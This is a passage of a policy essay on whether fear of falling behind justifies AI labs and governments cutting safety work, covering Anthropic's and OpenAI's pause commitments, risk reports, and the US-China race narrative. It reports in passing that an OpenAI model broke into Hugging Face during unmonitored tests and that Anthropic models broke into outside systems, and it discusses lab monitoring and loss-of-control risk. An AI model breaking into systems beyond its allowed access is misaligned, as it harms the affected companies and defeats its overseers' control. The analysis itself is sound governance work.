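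OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so it should be easy to spot. Astra would have been an obvious occasion to use it, but OpenAI tightened its requirements instead. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation, wider monitoring and a slower training schedule, and does not mention rivals' safeguards. Some training and testing of Astra continued, however, under new security controls. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on whether those controls were the safeguards it had promised to specify first.

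OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its legal duties in California and the European Union, says that the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce them. That passage makes no exception for careless rivals, though OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

### Does one lab's caution lower the total risk?

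Total risk depends on every developer, but how much one lab's caution helps varies with the kind of danger. In an illustrative case involving accidents, each of four labs has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with its own models, which makes the chance of at least one catastrophe 7.8%. If one lab stops, the total falls to 5.9%, even if the other three carry on as before. The Hugging Face breach was this kind of danger. OpenAI's model caused it during OpenAI's own tests, so better containment at OpenAI would have helped however careless other labs were.

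Deliberate misuse is different, because a terrorist can choose between models. If three labs block requests for help with a biological weapon but a fourth lab's equally capable model does not, the terrorist will use that model. The other three labs' safeguards will achieve little until the fourth lab blocks these requests too.

Anthropic's promises do not follow this pattern. It protects against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do, although that is where one lab's caution is most easily wasted. Its promises to delay depend on rivals, and they concern models that automate research, where a lab's own accidents matter a great deal.

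Anthropic could reply that accidents at different labs aren't independent if the danger comes mainly from whichever lab automates AI research first. Suppose a careful lab in first place would have a 2% chance of disaster and a careless one 5%. If the careful lab pauses and the careless one takes its place, the risk rises from 2% to 5%. The labs' argument is strongest in this case, which assumes that coming second carries little risk and that the careful lab would lose its lead if it paused for as long as necessary.

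The argument also assumes that the lab making it is more careful than its rivals, since a lab that is no safer can't claim that the world needs it to stay ahead. Each lab has reason to think it is the careful one but may be wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems during tests.

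A pause might also influence competitors. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had paused under its old policy, it would have sent a credible signal that it thought the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to act. They think Anthropic would not have the same effect if it described the danger as unacceptable in a risk report while defending a release. A pause is credible because the company gives up revenue. But the signal only helps if competitors or governments respond, and a lab can't know beforehand that they will.

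### What a lab loses by pausing

Anthropic does not say how long a lab could pause before losing its ability to do safety research. The length matters because a lab that paused for a month would still have its staff, its chips and models close to the best available, but after two years it would be studying obsolete models.

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is a small test of how pausing training affects a lab. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training with rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its account on August 18. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

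Safety research suffered less than the labs' argument suggests. OpenAI had to move its work on Astra to more secure systems before resuming it, and it moved safety and alignment work first. So a lab can stop much of its capability work while its safety researchers keep working on a frontier model, at least for a short time. Anthropic's argument leaves out this option because it treats a pause as all or nothing.

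But two weeks is too short to show what a long pause would do, and OpenAI could absorb the delay. It also paused after one of its models had broken into another company, when carrying on as normal would have carried risks too. A lab that paused because of a forecast alone would find it harder to explain the delay to investors and customers.

OpenAI slowed down on its own without having to show that its rivals were equally careful. This is some evidence that Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider" pausing could lead to an actual pause, and that competition leaves a lab some room to slow down.

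### Who judges the rivals

Anthropic's promise to delay lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead. The policy doesn't give a number of months, a test for measuring the lead, or an outside judge.

The delay also uses up the lead it depends on. If Anthropic is three months ahead and needs six months to make a model safe, the promise will expire within three months, with the work at best half done. The policy therefore guarantees more time for safety only when the lead is long, and Anthropic has been telling investors that its competition is strong.

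Labs keep their best models secret for months, so any figure Anthropic chose would be hard to apply. But Anthropic chose to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It could instead have promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that one was. A lab that fears falling behind will seldom find the evidence Anthropic requires, because it will tend to assume that its rivals have better models they haven't released.

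Two labs could also cite each other as a reason not to delay. Suppose they are level, have both adopted Anthropic's wording, and both lack strong safeguards. Neither has then promised to delay, because the other lacks strong safeguards. If both had them, each would have promised to match the other. The wording therefore helps to maintain strong safeguards once every leading lab has them, but it doesn't help labs adopt them in the first place.

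OpenAI's fourth condition guards against this better, but it can still let the least protective lab set the minimum for every other lab. Suppose safeguards could be scored, and lab A scores 10 and lab B scores 6. Under OpenAI's clause, A may lower its safeguards but must stay above 6, while B may not lower its own because A's are stronger. If a third lab reaches the same threshold with a score of 2, both A and B may drop to just above 2, provided they judge that this adds little to the overall risk.

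Even that floor depends on accurate scoring. A lab knows its own safeguards in detail but its rival's mostly from public documents, so A and B might each sincerely believe it is the one with 10. Each could then cut its safeguards while believing it was still the safer lab. Of OpenAI's four conditions, only the promise to share information would let outsiders catch this mistake.

Anthropic has one promise meant to raise standards (third row of the table). Williams and Freund think it supports a race to the top, the hope that one lab's higher standards will push its rivals to match them. The promise applies even in a close race with careless competitors, because a single lab with a better safeguard can trigger it. But Anthropic only has to make a significant effort to match the safeguard, and only when doing so would be no more of a burden than it was for the competitor. OpenAI's new monitoring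 could be a first test of the promise, if Anthropic judges it better than its own.

### Strong promises broken and weak promises kept

Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had for a promise it did not expect to keep. It could pause anyway and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the exception later, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

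OpenAI's history gives some support to this view. The blogger recalls that OpenAI's original framework promised audits by qualified, independent third parties, and says OpenAI ignored it. The 2025 version offers outside testing only when OpenAI decides a model warrants it. The blogger calls this "weaker but more honest".

Yet a promise to pause can be useful before it has to be kept. Anthropic says its earlier policy acted as a "forcing function" that pushed different teams to finish safety work that commercial priorities would otherwise have delayed. It built its current protections against biological and chemical misuse under that policy, and Karnofsky stresses how much effort they took. If the prospect of a pause helped get that work done, the promise was useful even if Anthropic would never have paused.

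Anthropic hopes to get the same benefit from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals on which it grades itself. It says the goals are "not hard commitments". Missing one would embarrass the company but not delay a model, so its commercial teams have less reason to care whether the safety work is finished.

Strong promises are also easier to check. Because OpenAI had promised to hold audits, the blogger could point out that it had skipped them. Nobody will be able to prove that Anthropic failed to consider a pause strongly enough. Admitting that a commitment is weak is better than pretending it is strong, but a weak commitment still gives employees, journalists and regulators less to hold a company to.

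Anthropic had options between an absolute promise and a permission. Williams and Freund suggest that it could require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of ability. It could also have promised to pause for a fixed period, say 60 days, whenever it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. That would limit how far it could fall behind, so the labs' argument is much weaker against such a promise than against an open-ended one.

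Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic believes no lab can act alone, it should campaign harder for rules that bind every lab. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should ideally judge whether all frontier developers have made their case for safety, but Karnofsky has said that sufficient regulation does not look likely. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for a combination of collective action by labs and government intervention to pace AI development.

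### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months in place of the promise to pause. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It must also say when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The reports also cover some models that the public can't use.

Anthropic may find that models like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defend going ahead partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. If so, it must describe how its abilities and safeguards compare with theirs, how far the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally decide, but if the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit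 Trust must both approve the report.

These rules make it harder to use competitors as an excuse after the fact, because the company has to put the excuse in writing and get it approved. They don't prevent a release that the board and the trust both support. Anthropic's staff write the comparison, and they have the same limited knowledge of rivals that makes Appendix A hard to apply.

Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions, or when the trust demands one. The trust must also approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish what they like, including criticism, except for confidential information. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, but it doesn't yet require them to finish before the board and the trust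 consider the report, so their criticism could arrive after the decision.

In July, Anthropic also narrowed access to complete reports within the company. It had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with few redactions. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. Both reasons are plausible, but fewer employees can now check whether the public version leaves out something important.

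OpenAI has gone further in one respect by letting outsiders work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. Such reviews could make rival-dependent promises easier to apply. Anthropic has to match its competitors' safeguards only if it has strong evidence that those safeguards are good, and a published assessment by people who had worked inside OpenAI would be much better evidence than anything Anthropic could gather from outside.

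## The national case: a country that falls behind loses prosperity and power

Outside assessments might help rival labs trust one another's safeguards, and a law that bound every American lab would go further. It would also weaken the business version of the claim about falling behind, because a rule that slows OpenAI and Anthropic equally leaves neither behind the other. The national version is the main objection to such a law. American rules don't bind Chinese labs, so a law that slowed all American labs equally could still leave them behind Chinese ones.

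People who make this objection argue that AI will make countries richer and militarily stronger, and that most of the gains will go to whichever country leads. If so, rules that slow a country's own labs would let a rival take those gains.

### The American version

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". It expects AI to bring new medicines, materials and sources of energy, and concludes that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape".

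In the plan, the White House told federal agencies to find and remove rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also told them to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, and to limit funding that those rules might make less effective, though it promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws, which is listed on the government's page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. But the plan also called for work on testing frontier models for national security risks and on making AI easier to control, so the White House was objecting to legal obligations more than to safety research.

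At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, a warning that Adamson and Madhani (2025) described as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

Trump repeated the argument in September 2026, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), and said winning would help address the risks. Two weeks later, just after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump ruled out both "putting on brakes" and working with China on AI. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)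 quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The administration has nevertheless accepted some oversight. On September 29, executives from major AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for stronger internal controls and reviews of models. Trump then created the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work and keep the United States in the lead, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). On December 3, its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors, though the accord isn't binding (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)).

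Officials disagree about how much oversight is compatible with winning the race. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, are wary of anything that might slow development. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, told Curi that everyone agrees with the president that "we need to win".

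Some of the White House's objections to regulation don't depend on China. Kupor also argued that rigid laws would quickly become obsolete, and Vance said in Paris that onerous rules would unfairly benefit established companies. Either could be a good reason to avoid legislation even if China had no AI labs. The race may therefore be only part of the reason for the administration's policy, even though it comes up in nearly every speech.

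### Europe and China

European leaders make the argument from the position of already being behind. In a September 2024 report on the European Union's competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called the problem "an existential challenge". According to Fortune (2024), he wanted up to €800 billion of extra investment a year, about 5% of the EU's economic output. ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) describes the alternative as "a slow agony" and says the report questioned the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

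Draghi applied the word "existential" to much more than AI. His report also dealt with climate targets, defence and raw materials, and Europe's weak productivity growth began long before chatbots. He saw AI as an opportunity to reverse the decline, which is a milder claim than saying Europe will be ruined unless it builds frontier models.

Official Chinese statements promote AI development but also warn of its dangers. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unexpected goals and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. Some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Meanwhile, Chinese labs are openly pursuing self-improvement. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model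 to be "fully self-training".

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it far from clear that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They don't see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. An American official could still read Zhipu's ambition as proof that China will not wait. It is some evidence against the paper's view, but it reflects the plans of a company, not the government.

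Trump also softened his refusal to cooperate. On November 20, after meeting Xi again, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said both sides wanted humans involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting adds few details.

### An argument for speed and for restraint

AI companies and their investors use the national argument when they ask governments for favourable rules. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which develops AI models, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Sacks said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose its lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

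Amodei shares this fear but concludes that democracies can slow down, though only by as much as they are ahead. In the September essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because Chinese projects would take risks that American companies avoid and could then dominate democracies militarily. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes the essay and agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger without showing how a better model would lead to domination.

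Amodei's limit resembles Anthropic's own promise to delay a highly capable model only while the company has a significant lead. At the national level, the limit allows all American labs to slow down at once, so no lab has to give up its position against domestic rivals. The size of the American lead also matters for safety, because a longer lead leaves more time for safety work.

Limits on exports of AI chips can lengthen that lead without slowing any American lab. They appeal both to people who want to win the race and to people who want more time for safety. The White House's 2025 plan called for enforcing these limits more strongly, yet the government has repeatedly loosened them, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. If an administration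 rejects safety rules because China might catch up, it has less reason to let China buy chips that would help it do so.

### How long a lead lasts

Trump claims that America leads "by a lot" but doesn't name a measure, and Bauschard asks what it leads in. One country could have the best model for hard mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, hospitals and vehicles. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although counts vary with the definition. But military power also requires minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, which a better model doesn't provide by itself.

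Sacks's estimate at least allows a calculation of how long the American lead would last if American labs slowed down. Suppose Chinese labs are L months behind and both countries' labs have been moving at the same speed. If American labs slow to a fraction s of that speed while Chinese labs keep their pace, the gap shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so the lead lasts L / (1 − s) months.

| Speed of American labs | How long a six-month lead lasts | How long a nine-month lead lasts |
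|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 9 months |
| 50% of normal | 1 year | 1 year 6 months |
| 80% of normal | 2 years 6 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 95% of normal | 10 years | 15 years |

*Illustrative, using the range Sacks gave in June 2026.*

A complete halt would quickly erase the six-month American lead, but most safety rules slow labs much less than that. Even if rules requiring monitoring like OpenAI's slowed all American research by a fifth, China would need at least two and a half years to catch up, which gives a government plenty of time to notice and change course. If chip controls also cut Chinese labs' speed by a tenth, the lead would last five years.

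The formula leaves out imitation. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs that learn from American models would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, so the lead would last longer than the table suggests. But the gap could close much faster if Chinese models began to speed up Chinese AI research while American labs were holding back.

Delays also add up. Ten rules that each slow labs by 2% would together slow them by about 18%, and no single agency would feel responsible for the total. The national argument is more persuasive against many small rules together than against any one of them. A government could limit the combined delay, though it would first have to measure the country's lead better than anyone now does.

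### Building models or using them

The economic half of the national case assumes that prosperity goes to the country that builds the best models. The White House's own plan casts doubt on this, describing the bottleneck to realising AI's potential as "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models. *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026) likewise attributes AI's economic impact mainly to its spread across firms and industries, and links Europe's weakness to slow adoption, particularly by small and medium-sized companies.

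Two leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, together take in about $118 billion a year at their latest rates, or about 0.4% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. If using AI made the economy 1% more productive, the gain would be $300 billion a year, more than twice the labs' combined revenue. A country that rented every model from abroad could get most of that gain and pay for the models out of it.

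Building AI could become more valuable. OpenAI forecasts revenue for 2030 equal to more than 1% of today's American economy. How much of AI's value goes to the builders depends on competition. As long as several labs sell similar models, customers can bargain, and most of the benefit goes to the businesses that use the models. A single lab far ahead of the rest could charge much more, and the country that taxed its profits would gain at the expense of the lab's customers.

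A country that only rents models also depends on whoever supplies them. The White House wants America's allies to build on American technology, and a supplier that dominates the market can raise prices or withdraw access during a dispute. So a government might reasonably pay for domestic models as insurance. Those models would need to be good enough to keep hospitals and factories running, which is much easier than matching frontier models.

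If adoption is the bottleneck, safety rules could even help. The White House lists a complex regulatory landscape among the causes of slow adoption in sectors such as healthcare, but also distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital that won't buy a model because nobody can vouch for it might buy one that has passed a recognised test. Badly designed rules can delay useful products, but a test that slows a lab by a month could still make the country richer if it leads thousands of cautious organisations to start using AI a year earlier.

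### When a small lead could be decisive

Defenders of the national case can accept all this about ordinary products but argue that military and self-improving AI are different. If AI can improve itself, a three-month lead could amount to years of progress, and those three months might be long enough for the United States to use a weapon that China could not yet counter, or the other way around.

Rendall and colleagues write that some analysts fear AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter an attack, and it could lose its independence. Productive uses of AI, such as in hospitals, would not make up for that loss.

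Some doubt that a lead would work this way. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it matters much. New weapons also take years to procure and produce, however quickly AI designs them. These are good reasons to think that a few months' lead in models will seldom become a few months' lead in military power, but they are weaker if AI also speeds up manufacturing.

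Pursuing a decisive lead is also dangerous because a rival that sees it coming may act to stop it. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI programmes before the advantage became lasting. Rendall and colleagues find a preventive war between nuclear powers hard to imagine today, but think it would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

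Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States to race in a widely read 2024 essay, argued that a lead also helps with safety. A country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on making its AI safe. This is a better argument for leading than Trump's general promise that winning will help with the risks, because it explains how. But it only works if the leader is willing to slow down at some point, and in September Trump gave America's large lead as a reason not to slow down.

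A government that thinks second place means defeat may never accept a delay for safety work. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative was lagging behind a rival. Yet AI that could disarm a nuclear power would be at least as dangerous to a government that lost control of it. Officials who cite that capability to show the value of a lead should also consider it when deciding how much safety work to do before switching such a system on.

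## The critics' case: the race story serves its tellers and makes itself true

Officials who would accept a serious risk of catastrophe to avoid coming second should be sure that there is a race. Critics of the race narrative doubt that there is, and make two objections that are often treated as one. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, lists both in one sentence: the narrative promotes the commercial interests of tech firms and defence contractors, and it creates "self-reinforced militarisation".

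Critics make two objections to the race story. The first is that it is self-serving, because a company can gain money or lighter regulation by saying it is in a race, whether or not it is. The second is that it is self-fulfilling. People who believe in a race hurry, their rivals see this and hurry too, and soon there is a race, even if everyone was sincere.

The race story gives sincere believers, but not cynics, a reason to rush safety tests, so sincerity may be the bigger problem inside a lab. Journalists can expose a self-serving story by showing who profits from it, but that won't calm a believer, who needs evidence that rivals are holding back.

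### What companies gain from the story

The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, head of the defence supplier Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with it and collects many similar cases.

Several of the critics' examples concern regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support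 every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite the copyright argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Copyright limits could slow American labs, but loosening them would also save OpenAI a lot of money. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the deregulation that officials and AI firms obtain by talking about national security.

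The story can also attract public money. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry's power, published *AI Nationalism(s)* (Kak, 2024), a collection of essays on "AI industrial policy", meaning the investment, regulation and spending with which governments try to build national strength in AI. The essays challenge the focus on competitiveness and consider what the public gets. The institute finds that the national policies it surveyed have mostly reinforced the idea that AI is important enough to deserve government strategies and spending. For instance, a minister might tell a supermarket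 chain to pay for its own warehouse but subsidise a data centre because AI is "strategic", without asking who will use it.

Finally, labs can use the race story to excuse broken promises. Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a race gives labs that neglect safety a "convenient alibi". A lab that missed a testing deadline because its teams were disorganised can blame its competitors, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise.

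Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who contributed to the work behind Transformer's article, goes further and argues that the central claim is false. In a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that the US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He adds that many prominent promoters of the race story stand to benefit through investments and looser rules.

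Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that artificial general intelligence was close, and that the government was promoting the use of AI across the economy. They saw no sign of a Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that China's main plan for AI doesn't mention general intelligence, though a five-year plan in March 2026 did refer to exploring paths towards it.

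Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the race to general intelligence is real but "is being run between U.S. companies". Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism therefore applies to the national version of the falling-behind claim and supports part of the business version.

Profiting from a claim does not make it false. Companies that sell smoke alarms, for example, are right that fires are dangerous. The stronger evidence of self-interest is that companies draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Neither conclusion follows from the race alone, and each suits the company that draws it.

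### Why countries don't compete as companies do

The economist Paul Krugman made a similar complaint about an earlier panic over national decline. *Competitiveness* (Krugman, 1994) argues that it is a mistake to think of countries as big corporations. A company that can't pay its workers and lenders closes, but countries "do not go out of business". Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers, so Pepsi's success tends to hurt Coca-Cola. Rich countries are each other's main customers and suppliers, so a more productive Japan sells Americans better goods and buys more of theirs.

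Krugman tested this with American data. If foreign competition were making Americans poorer, the purchasing power of what they produced would have grown much more slowly than the amount they produced.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Growth in its purchasing power, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–73 | 1.85% | 1.87% |
| 1973–90 | 0.73% | 0.65% |

Growth in purchasing power slowed badly after 1973, but weaker productivity at home accounted for 91% of the slowdown, so foreign competition could have caused only a small part of it.

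By this reasoning, labs are like Coke and Pepsi. OpenAI earns very little from Anthropic's staff, and a business customer that moves to Claude may stop paying for ChatGPT. Krugman's argument therefore doesn't refute the business version of the claim. It does weaken the economic half of the national version, because if AI makes Chinese factories more productive, Americans can buy cheaper goods. The argument doesn't apply to the military half, since Krugman makes an exception for status and power, where one country's rise lowers another's rank. His data also come from a world in which no country could monopolise something as widely useful as frontier AI might become.

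Krugman also explains why leaders like the language of competition. It is exciting, it makes hard problems look solvable, and it helps politicians justify painful choices or avoid them. Jacques Delors, then head of the European Commission, blamed unemployment on weak competitiveness, which let him avoid discussing the costs of the welfare state. Bill Clinton used the same language to sell spending cuts and tax rises. Both examples show that a story can help its tellers politically even if it earns them no money.

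Krugman warned that when economists adopted such language in the hope of promoting sensible policies, others used their credibility to promote bad ones. Something similar has happened with AI. Under President Biden, officials and researchers worried about powerful AI used the race with China to argue for limits on chip exports. Transformer describes how the Trump administration kept invoking the race but used it to justify a sharp reversal in policy.

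The ITIF (2011), an innovation policy think tank, called Krugman's view misguided and said that refusing to believe you are in a race is "a sure sign that you're going to lose". Its evidence was a ranking that placed the United States last of 40 countries and regions for improvement in innovation competitiveness over the previous decade. But a country that starts near the top has less room to improve, and American companies went on to build the world's leading AI labs despite the low ranking.

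### Investing in a future nobody can calculate

Krugman thought better arithmetic could correct the mistake. Investors in AI can't check their beliefs so easily, because someone financing a data centre for 2030 can't look up what models will earn that year or whether there will be one dominant lab or several.

The sociologist Jens Beckert argues that investors in this position rely on "fictional expectations", shared pictures of the future that let them act as if they knew what was coming. These pictures are fictional in the sense that they are imagined, though they may turn out to be accurate. Someone has to supply them, and a lab that needs money has a strong incentive to supply convincing ones.

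*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Ordinary hype ends in disappointment when the product arrives, but "deep hype" lasts longer because it is about a transformation of civilisation at some vague date, which nobody can check. Hype also creates the impression that an opportunity will soon be gone. The falling-behind claim has the same effect on investors, since a permanent lead is worth paying for only before somebody else has it.

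Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that artificial general intelligence lacked "clear definition or technical feasibility", but the doubt about feasibility has become harder to defend. The labs have also made claims that are easier to check. OpenAI has forecast a specific revenue figure for 2030, and investors noticed within weeks when the company's growth stalled.

Forecasts can also bind the people who make them. The sociologist Harro van Lente, whose 1993 research Belsunces Gonçalves draws on, studied how a technological promise turns into a requirement once others accept it. Suppose the head of a lab says at a conference that its next model will do an accountant's work within a year. An accounting firm stops hiring trainees, a software company designs a product around the model, and new employees accept shares priced on the forecast. The speaker may have meant it as a guess, but withdrawing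 it would hurt everyone who relied on it, so the lab tries to make it come true.

### How sincere people can start a race

Elon Musk said some years ago, in a remark that the Future of Life Institute quoted, that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor that races will crush one that doesn't. A company that believes this will race, which gives its competitors a reason to believe it too.

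In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were among the first to treat talk of a race as a danger in itself. They assess the risks of both a race narrative and an actual race, including incentives to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and look for descriptions of AI development that would encourage collaboration. They write that the rhetoric already reflected real changes in strategy, as companies competed for a limited pool of researchers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites them and argues that a race makes safety precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

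A hypothetical case shows how belief alone can change what labs do. Two labs have each finished a model and can release it now or spend three months testing it. A rushed release costs a lab $6 billion in repairs and lost trust. A lab that waits while its rival rushes loses $10 billion in sales, of which $4 billion goes to the rival and the rest to other companies. If both wait, neither loses anything.

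| Chance that the rival rushes | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from rushing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| One in three | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 50% | $5.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

Both labs wait while they put the chance at 20%. Then a widely read essay persuades both that the chance is 50%. They rush and each lose $6 billion, though nobody lied or wanted this outcome. Each lab concludes from the other's release that the essay was right.

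The example works only because a lab that rushes alone gains less than rushing costs. If it took $8 billion from its rival instead of $4 billion, rushing would pay whatever the rival did, and changing people's beliefs would make no difference. So how often talk of a race matters depends on how much a lab gains by going first.

The same can happen between governments. Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. When one country invests in AI to protect itself, the other sees a threat and invests more, and each investment looks like proof that the race was real all along. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. Sacks told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan made things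 very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The argument depends on one country's actions having this kind of effect in the other, and Sacks's account is evidence from only one conversation.

Racing can also help the rival catch up. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. The release still showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may cause competitors to speed up too.

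### From a forecast to a release date at OpenAI

OpenAI's finances in 2026 show most of the steps by which a story about the future can become pressure in the present.

In February, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute, and by July the forecast had risen to $856 billion, as Stan reports. The forecast then turned into contracts, which are harder to change because a company usually has to pay to get out of them. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments for computing infrastructure at $750 billion through 2030.

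OpenAI had to pay for its contracts, so it needed revenue that investors would believe in. In October it tried to reassure them with a target for annualized revenue (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*). The target was reportedly $70 billion or more by the end of the year (Huxiu, 2026, *OpenAI被困在增长里* ["OpenAI is trapped in growth"]), which required growth of about 40% in a single quarter. That didn't look impossible, because revenue had grown by nearly 50% in the previous quarter and customers had liked GPT-6, which came out in September. But the target made OpenAI financially dependent on the success of its next model.

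GPT-6.2 came out on November 17 to poor reviews. The developer Theo Browne published a long letter titled "Why I hate GPT-6.2 Astra", which he had written to OpenAI while testing the model. Altman admitted on launch day that the company had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to use. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $20 billion short of its target. The company expected to use up $45 billion in cash over the year, 80% more than planned, and had cut the goal for its funding round by a third.

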